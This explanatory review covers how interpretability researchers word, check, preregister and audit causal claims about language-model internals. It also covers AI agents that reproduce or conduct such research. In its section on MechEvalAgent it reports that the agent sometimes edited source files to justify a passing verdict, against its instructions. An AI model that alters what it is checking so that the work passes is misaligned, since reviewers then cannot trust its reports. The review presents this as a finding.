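Most people learn about a finding from a sentence in an abstract, and the verb in that sentence largely determines what they think the experiment showed. "Refusal is decodable from layer 16" can become "layer 16 encodes refusal" without anyone running another test. A reader who doesn't know the method can't tell that the second sentence needs more evidence than the first.

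| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats its controls on held-out prompts | "Harmfulness is decodable from layer 16 on these prompts" | "Layer 16 encodes harmfulness" |
| Restoring a clean activation brings back the answer | "Restoring this head changes the output on these prompts" | "This head is the circuit" |
| Ablating a component breaks the behaviour | "Replacing this head's output with its average lowers accuracy on these prompts" | "The model cannot do the task without this head" |
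| Ablating a component changes nothing | "The model can do the task without this head" | "This head plays no part in the task" |
| Adding a direction changes behaviour more than random directions do | "Adding this direction raises the refusal rate" | "The model represents refusal along this direction" |
| A small circuit reproduces most of the behaviour | "These 26 heads are enough to keep 87% of the logit difference" | "These 26 heads are the mechanism" |
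| An effect is no larger than the control's | "We have not established that the model uses this property at this site" | "The model does not use this property" |

The pairs for probing, patching, ablation and steering follow guidance from Joshi and colleagues. The middle column mostly describes what the researcher did and what changed as a result, while the right column describes what the model does without intervention. Joshi and colleagues praise the paper on probes for Gemini for keeping to wording like that in the middle column. The paper reported how well the probes worked as monitors and avoided verbs such as "represents" and "computes".

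"Encodes" causes the most confusion because some researchers mean only that a probe can predict the property, while others mean that the model uses it. Even Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent. In their worked examples, they rule out "encodes" when the only evidence is a probe, but in their one-page checklist, they give "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Avoiding the word, or defining it where it first appears, is safer.

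An ablation can show that a component was "necessary" on the tested prompts, under one kind of replacement. Joshi and colleagues use the word more strictly, calling a component necessary only if no alternative could produce the same behaviour, which an ablation cannot establish.

### How often is the wording too strong?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and gave each one two scores from 1 to 3, based on Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. One score was for what the method can establish and the other for what the wording asserts. "Predicts" scored 1, "mediates" scored 2, and "encodes" and "the circuit" scored 3. A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method:

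gap = max(0, wording score − method score)

One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method score. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap between wording and evidence, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The wording was one level too strong in 76 of these, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". It was two levels too strong in the other 23, typically because a paper used "encodes" for a probing result. There would have been fewer gaps if the codebook had defined "encodes" as the checklist does. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the strong wording, since the rate of gaps was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers.

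In 12 of the 99 claims, the gap came only from the word "the" or from a conventional verb. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit the researchers found. Excluding these claims lowers the rate to 47.0%.

Seven language models then scored the same claims using the same codebook. Joshi and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the models agreed with each other. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.66 for the method scores and 0.56 for the wording scores, against a target of 0.6 set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording score for only 34% of the claims.

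The headline figure therefore depends a good deal on who scores the claims. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of them, and Mistral Large found one in 66%. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session, where it could search for papers and had human oversight. "Between a third and two thirds" would be a safer summary than "roughly half".

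The team checked only 43 claims, from 12 papers, against the originals by hand, and 84% needed no correction. Most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. Agreement among the seven models is weak evidence that their scores are right, because the models were trained on much of the same interpretability literature and may reflect its habits.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They measured how strongly a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the results were true. They also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". Several groups have replicated the findings of one paper with gaps, which had described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm.

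### Do papers state their assumptions?

A claim can use a modest verb and still depend on assumptions that the reader never sees. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should state them. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the measured effect to support the causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

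- The proposed circuit includes every path that produces the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a path that is normally inactive.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

A large patching effect doesn't test the first two assumptions, because the effect could pass through a normally inactive path, or there could be other paths that nobody tested. Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score on some test as if it also established these assumptions.

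To find out how common this is, they had two people code 30 papers. The coders recorded no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30, but this is weak evidence because they saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract has no room for such a section, so the count would probably have been zero even if every paper contained one.

A smaller audit provides better evidence. One coder searched the main text of ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to assumptions, although six discussed some of theirs. Lin and Liu picked the papers to cover several methods, so the result cannot be used to estimate how common such sections are in the field. It suggests that researchers rarely collect their assumptions in one place, which is a milder criticism than saying they ignore them.

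The two coders of the larger audit often disagreed. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper substituted a test score for a statement of assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did so, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They take the low agreement on disclosure as a further sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts were the wrong place to look.

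### Applying the disclosure rule to one claim

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where a researcher who claims a causal effect is expected to state the assumptions behind it. Their rule has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. If it is about a cause, name the strategy that supports it.
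3. List the assumptions in the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

"Name mover head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small choose the right name on the indirect-object task" is a causal claim based on activation patching. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, restoring this head had the largest effect of any head.

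| Assumption | Possible test | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The patch works through a path that the model normally uses | Repeat the patch while keeping later neurons within their normal range | The head "can change" the choice, but may not normally do so |
| The logit difference measures the choice of name | Also compare the full output distributions | The claim covers only the scores of the two names |
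| The head matters as much in an ordinary run as in the corrupted one | Corrupt the head in the clean run | The claim covers only what restoring the head does |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the last of these tests, and the assumption failed. A fair version of the claim "head 9.9 moves the name to the output" would be longer but would still fit in an abstract: "On 1,000 pairs of prompts, restoring head 9.9 raised GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name more than restoring any other head, but corrupting head 9.9 in an ordinary run had little effect."

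Lin and Liu apply the rule to the whole 26-head circuit and ask for a statement that it includes every path behind the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had already found that the circuit omits some of these paths. Under the rule, this finding would appear next to the claim, and "the circuit" would become "a circuit that accounts for most of the behaviour".

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become a formality, and they want reviewers to look for real tests. Researchers could also avoid the rule by not using causal language. Someone with good patching evidence might write "is associated with" to save effort, which would understate the result. The rule works best if reviewers object to overly weak claims as well as overly strong ones.

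### Can a counterfactual be computed exactly?

Joshi and colleagues place counterfactual claims, which they consider "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", above claims about interventions. Their view makes sense in medicine, where a patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it, and the doctor doesn't know everything else that affected the recovery.

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network, then run the same prompt again and change a single activation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how an input becomes an output. Asiaee notes that there is no extra randomness inside the network, so a given prompt and intervention always produce the same result. Uncertainty arises only when a researcher generalises from the prompts and interventions they sampled.

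*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. For one input, a hidden value in a tiny network is −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which means "false". Setting the hidden value to 1.34 and recomputing the rest shows that the network would have output 0.48, which means "true", with that value.

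The same reasoning applies to an example from Joshi and colleagues. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". Running the patch answers this question, apart from rounding errors. They say ordinary patching can't answer it, because a researcher first has to infer the hidden factors behind the original run and then hold them fixed. But the prompt and the weights determine everything in that run, so keeping them the same holds those factors fixed.

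The objection is therefore right about single activations, as long as the researcher specifies the replacement. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this. They say it is an open question when patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual, and they distinguish counterfactuals about raw activations from counterfactuals about features extracted from those activations.

Sampling complicates claims about how an intervention would have changed a particular reply. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the counterfactual reply also depends on how the software turns a random number into a token. For example, a model might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, both before and after an intervention. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if it is below 0.5. With the same random numbers, no reply changes if the software keeps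 this rule after the intervention, but every reply changes if it switches to picking "yes" for numbers above 0.5. The rate of "yes" is 50% either way, so counting replies cannot show which rule applies.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, handle this by adding a random number to each token's logit, picking the token with the highest total, and reusing the same random numbers after the intervention. They argue that this rule is a natural choice, though not the only possible one. The problem does not arise if the model always picks the token with the highest logit, or if the question is about the logits themselves.

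### What did the patch change?

Giving an activation a human label introduces a more serious uncertainty. Anyone with the model can check exactly whether "With this activation, the model would have written 'Rome'" is true. "If the model had believed that the tower was in Rome, it would have written 'Rome'" also assumes that the swap changed only a belief about location. But the Colosseum prompt also differs from the Eiffel Tower prompt in the country, the age of the building and the words used.

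Labels for directions have the same problem when two properties always vary together, as sentiment and topic do in the earlier example from Joshi and colleagues. Rerunning the model on the same data cannot show which label is right, even if each result is exact.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much of a patching effect can be unrelated to the label. The study gave models multiple-choice questions that began with a hint, a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models rarely mentioned the hint when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used it internally while explaining.

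Patching activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the measured output by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations of this kind, whichever option the expert had named. After a correction for prompt length, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Without the second source, a researcher could have reported from the first result that the explanation depends on the expert's hint.

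A test of single directions gave a similar result. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions that captured which option the expert had named, with an R² of about 0.95. Erasing them had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint, but this was reliably more than the effect of erasing random directions that matched the spread of the activations. The study then scrambled the labels and fitted new directions by the same procedure. These should not have captured which option the expert named, but erasing them reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the original directions. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so the control was imperfect. It was still a much more informative test than the random directions, which alone would have appeared to support the claim.

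Eftekharizadeh describes these failures as "not established", because the models might use the hint at another site or in another form. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's criteria when the researcher replaced the activation's component along the direction with its value under a different hint. But this edit was roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which might explain the difference.

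Even if the edits had been the same size, the label would have been in doubt, because the models always had to explain the same answer. Moving the expert's endorsement to a different option therefore also made the expert disagree with the answer being explained. The result supports the claim "the explanation responds to this change in the hint", but not the more specific claim "the explanation responds to which option the expert named".

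## How are claims recorded, checked and revised?

A claim about a model's internals often changes several times as controls fail and samples grow. If a team keeps only the latest wording, readers can't tell what changed, and an abandoned claim can reappear in a later draft. A claim ledger helps prevent this by giving each claim one line, with its exact wording, the evidence for it and the result that would overturn it.

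Reblitz-Richardson kept a ledger of claims for the research programme on refusal and moral judgement. Any number in a draft without a matching line in the ledger counts as an error until someone adds the line. Withdrawn claims stay on a separate list beside their replacements. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which describes software that writes statistical reports from a ledger, adds useful fields for how strongly the writer may word each claim and which phrases are forbidden.

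The ledger also needs a fixed set of labels for a claim's status. *Verdicts*, an online guide to grading claims about mechanisms, uses five:

- **Proposed:** the claim is testable, but nobody has tested it with an intervention.
- **Causally suggestive:** a controlled ablation changes the behaviour.
- **Mechanistically supported:** the component is also sufficient, and its effect is specific to the behaviour.
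- **Triangulated:** methods with different assumptions agree.
- **Validated:** the account is complete within a stated scope.

Outside this scale, a claim is "underdetermined" if several explanations fit equally well and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. The weakest kind of evidence determines the label, so a striking patching result cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. The guide rates the indirect-object circuit as only "causally suggestive" based on its original evidence.

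### One entry, revised twice

In the earlier invented example, a team's probe for harmful requests barely beat a word-count classifier. Suppose the team has now tested both on 200 requests with misleading wording. The ledger entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Harmfulness is decodable from layer 16 by a linear probe, even when keywords mislead" |
| Model and site | The team's chat model; residual stream after layer 16, last token of the request |
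| Prompts | 200 new requests, half of them harmful |
| Result | 85% accuracy without retraining |
| Controls passed | Word-count classifier 55%, shuffled labels 50% |
| Rival explanations left | The probe detects tone or topic |
| Status | Supported as a claim about decodability; "proposed" as a claim about mechanism |
| What would overturn it | A text classifier that also reaches 85%, or chance accuracy on requests by other writers |

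The team then deletes the probe's direction while the model runs. The model now refuses 90 of the 100 harmful requests, down from 91. Someone drafts the sentence "The model does not use harmfulness when it refuses". Before accepting it, the team trains a new probe on the activations after the deletion, and this probe scores 84%.

| Field | After the ablation | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Result added | Deleting the direction changed refusals from 91 to 90 | A new probe scores 84% after the deletion |
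| Rival explanations left | As before; also, the model doesn't use harmfulness here, or the deletion left another copy | As before; the deletion did leave another copy, so either could be true of the model |
| Status | Decodability supported; use at this site in doubt | Decodability supported; use at this site untested |
| Next test | Refit the probe | Erase until a new probe scores at chance, and compare with random deletions of equal size |

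The original claim is unchanged by both revisions, because the ablation tested whether the model uses the direction, not whether a probe can read it. The team adds the drafted sentence to the list of withdrawn claims and replaces it with "Deleting one direction at layer 16 barely changed refusal, but harmfulness remained decodable". If the new probe had scored 50%, the team could have written that refusal on these prompts did not need linearly readable harmfulness at layer 16.

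### From 11 pairs to 42

Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of full activation swaps with swaps restricted to a moral subspace, in OLMo-3-7B, went through a similar sequence.

The first headline claim, based on 11 pairs of requests, was that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace. It rested on whether each swap's effect exceeded the smallest effect the experiment could detect, a limit that depends on the sample size. With 23 pairs, the limit for refusal was 0.024, so the restricted swap's effect of 0.028 counted as detected. With 11 pairs and the same scatter, the limit would have been about 0.034, and the same effect would have counted as absent.

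With 23 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson found that the restricted swap produced about a third of the full swap's effect on refusal and about half of its effect on moral judgement. The claim was weakened to "the restricted swap moves refusal less than the full swap does".

That claim was replaced after a further experiment varied the number of moral directions in the swap. The table shows the share of the full effect that each restricted swap reproduced.

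| Directions swapped | Moral judgement, 23 pairs | Refusal, 23 pairs | Refusal, 42 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 31% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 26% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 27% | 24% |

The effect on judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction achieved (31% with 23 pairs). The new claim was that refusal responds to a narrow harm signal and that adding more moral directions doesn't increase the effect on refusal.

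Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 pairs and made the pooled result from all 42 the main one. This is weaker confirmation than 42 new pairs would provide, because the pattern had already appeared in the first 23. The 19 new pairs alone gave an indeterminate result, though the gap was in the same direction. The paper also reports the same shares for moral judgement, to two decimal places, with 23 pairs and with 42. Such a close match would be surprising if the calculation included the new pairs, so these figures are worth checking.

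In June 2026, the programme also corrected one of its published papers. The paper's abstract had reported that fragility differed between early and late layers by a factor of 7 to 15 on its raw measure. Most of that difference came from the size of the activations, which varies between layers, and adjusting for size reduced the factor to about 2. Reblitz-Richardson also withdrew a reported decline in the measure later in training, because the adjusted values were flat.

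The error went unnoticed in earlier working sessions that covered the same result many times. A reviewer found it by rereading the ledger without the context of those sessions. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this doesn't show the programme's written checks would have caught the error before publication. A ledger makes such a rereading easier but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

### What preregistration adds

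Exploratory work looks for patterns and suggests explanations, while confirmatory work tests a prediction on data that wasn't used to form it. The two can involve identical experiments, so a reader of the finished paper often can't tell which kind was done.

Researchers preregister a study by writing down, before seeing the data, their prediction, their planned analysis and the rule for deciding whether the prediction succeeded. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that this lets readers separate predictions from explanations that the researchers thought of afterwards. In the template from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers are also asked to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because otherwise a team could register the one prompt that had already given the result it wanted.

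*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studies small language models that learn a grammatical rule during training and later stop following it. The paper reports the outcomes of all 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a check on the measurement or the intervention had failed. One prediction missed its threshold by only 0.008, a result that a team without a registered threshold could easily have presented as a success. Li and Sreedhar also trained extra models and left them unexamined so that later predictions could be tested on fresh data.

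Exploratory work can also improve a confirmatory test. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested whether a model had computed an intermediate value such as a + b or was only carrying copies of a and b. The test checked whether the activations favoured a + b in addition problems and a − b in subtraction problems. As a positive control, Merin applied the test to Qwen2.5-7B just before the model wrote the value, when the model must already have computed it, but the test did not detect the value.

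An exploratory analysis traced this to the probes, which could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy therefore could not show which function the model had computed. Merin switched to comparing how much of the variation in the activations each function explained. The new test's threshold came from 420 simulated cases without a computed value. Merin finalized the test before trying it on new controls, and it passed in two models.

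The new test gave a false positive in 1 of 270 further simulations. Adding a minimum signal size afterwards would have excluded that case, but Merin had not registered such a requirement and therefore reported that the test was not specific under its own rule.

A registered test can still be flawed. Another of Merin's registered tests classified a value in one small transformer as unused because the intervention was restricted in a way that excluded most of the directions carrying the value. A less restricted version of the same intervention changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

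### What preregistration costs

*Reproducibility* reports that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it. As of 2025, AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration.

A strict plan can also prevent an informative experiment. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a preliminary stage that ended before the planned causal experiment because the results had not met a strict behavioural criterion. Stopping avoids intervening on a model that may not be able to do the task, but if the criterion is too strict, researchers lose a useful result. For early work on an unfamiliar model, it seems better to explore openly and register only the follow-up.

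Readers also need a way to check the date of a registration. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) kept its plan in a private repository and published the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A reader can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the plan matches the original, but would need a timestamp from an independent registry to confirm that the researchers wrote the plan before they saw the results.

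### Shared guidelines for auditing

Ledgers and registrations are records that researchers keep of their own work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper presented at the ACL conference in 2026, calls for outside checks as well. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

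Under the proposal, a public platform would collect replications, negative results and criticisms that now get lost in forum threads and private messages. Researchers would turn recurring lessons from the platform into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, and would warn people following the claim if an assumption failed.

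The paper illustrates an audit with an invented medical study, in which a model flags descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors reproduce the patching results but notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect.

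Suppose "urgent", "not urgent" and an irrelevant third word each have a probability of one third. If a patch reduces the third word's probability to zero, the probability of "urgent" rises to one half, although it is still no more likely than "not urgent". The auditors conclude that the hospital cannot yet rely on the study.

The paper argues that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing them should not count as proof of quality. This answers reasonably well critics who may object that the field is too young for standards and that formal rules would discourage new methods. But such a system depends on people doing unglamorous work, and the platform had not attracted users when the paper appeared.

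The paper also suggests calculating an advisory validity score for each claim from the claims it depends on. *Verdicts* makes a good case against such scores, because a number like 0.73 implies more precision than the evidence supports. A warning that an assumption has failed would be useful even without a score.

### Checking research by running its code

A reviewer who reads only the paper cannot tell whether its code does what the text describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. It then tests whether the findings extend to new data or another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 10 written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the AI-produced projects replicated known studies, and half explored open questions.

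Three human experts evaluated the same projects with the same checklists, one expert per project. The agent agreed with them on more than 80% of judgements. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, plus 51 they had not listed. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, or let it read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

One project reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit. The agent got 0.72 and traced the difference to code that used only the first 20 examples, a limit missing from the report. Another project concluded that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The experts caught other errors that the agent missed, such as a reported average that came from a single task.

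Some of the 51 extra failures came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant, rather than from serious errors. The experts who rated the agent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 were three of the paper's authors, and independent raters might have given lower scores.

Bai and colleagues found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the projects, but this doesn't mean that over 90% of the findings were false. A project failed a check if the agent failed it in any of three runs, and many failures were coding errors that the research agents later fixed.

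The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. It therefore seems well suited to a first check before human review. Its work also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

### Can agreement with published findings show that an agent is good at research?

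AI agents can also do interpretability research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. They gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent chose its own experiments and could inspect attention, use the logit lens and run activation patching. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component.

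A second model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. By this measure, the agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one step. The comparison scored only the final explanation, so the agent got no credit for designing experiments that tested its hypotheses.

The published descriptions used for grading were not always reliable. One paper labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that described the head more accurately could have received a lower score.

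Claude could also give some of the answers from prior knowledge. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed groups of heads and their functions. This prior knowledge was easy to miss during the test because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. Its explanations also contained mistakes, so mistakes are not evidence that a model is working without prior knowledge.

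Haklay and colleagues tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance dropped sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, performance hardly changed. Claude may have recognised the pattern despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

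Haklay and colleagues also scored the agent's groups of attention heads without using published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads, then checked whether the agent had grouped nearby heads together. The score runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter groups. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03 and the published groups 0.21.

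In four of the five tasks scored with this measure, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. But on another task, the published groups scored only 0.02, which could mean that either the groups or the measure is poor. The measure also evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could put the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly. A researcher could test the description by using it to predict the result of a patch the agent has not run, preferably in an unpublished circuit.
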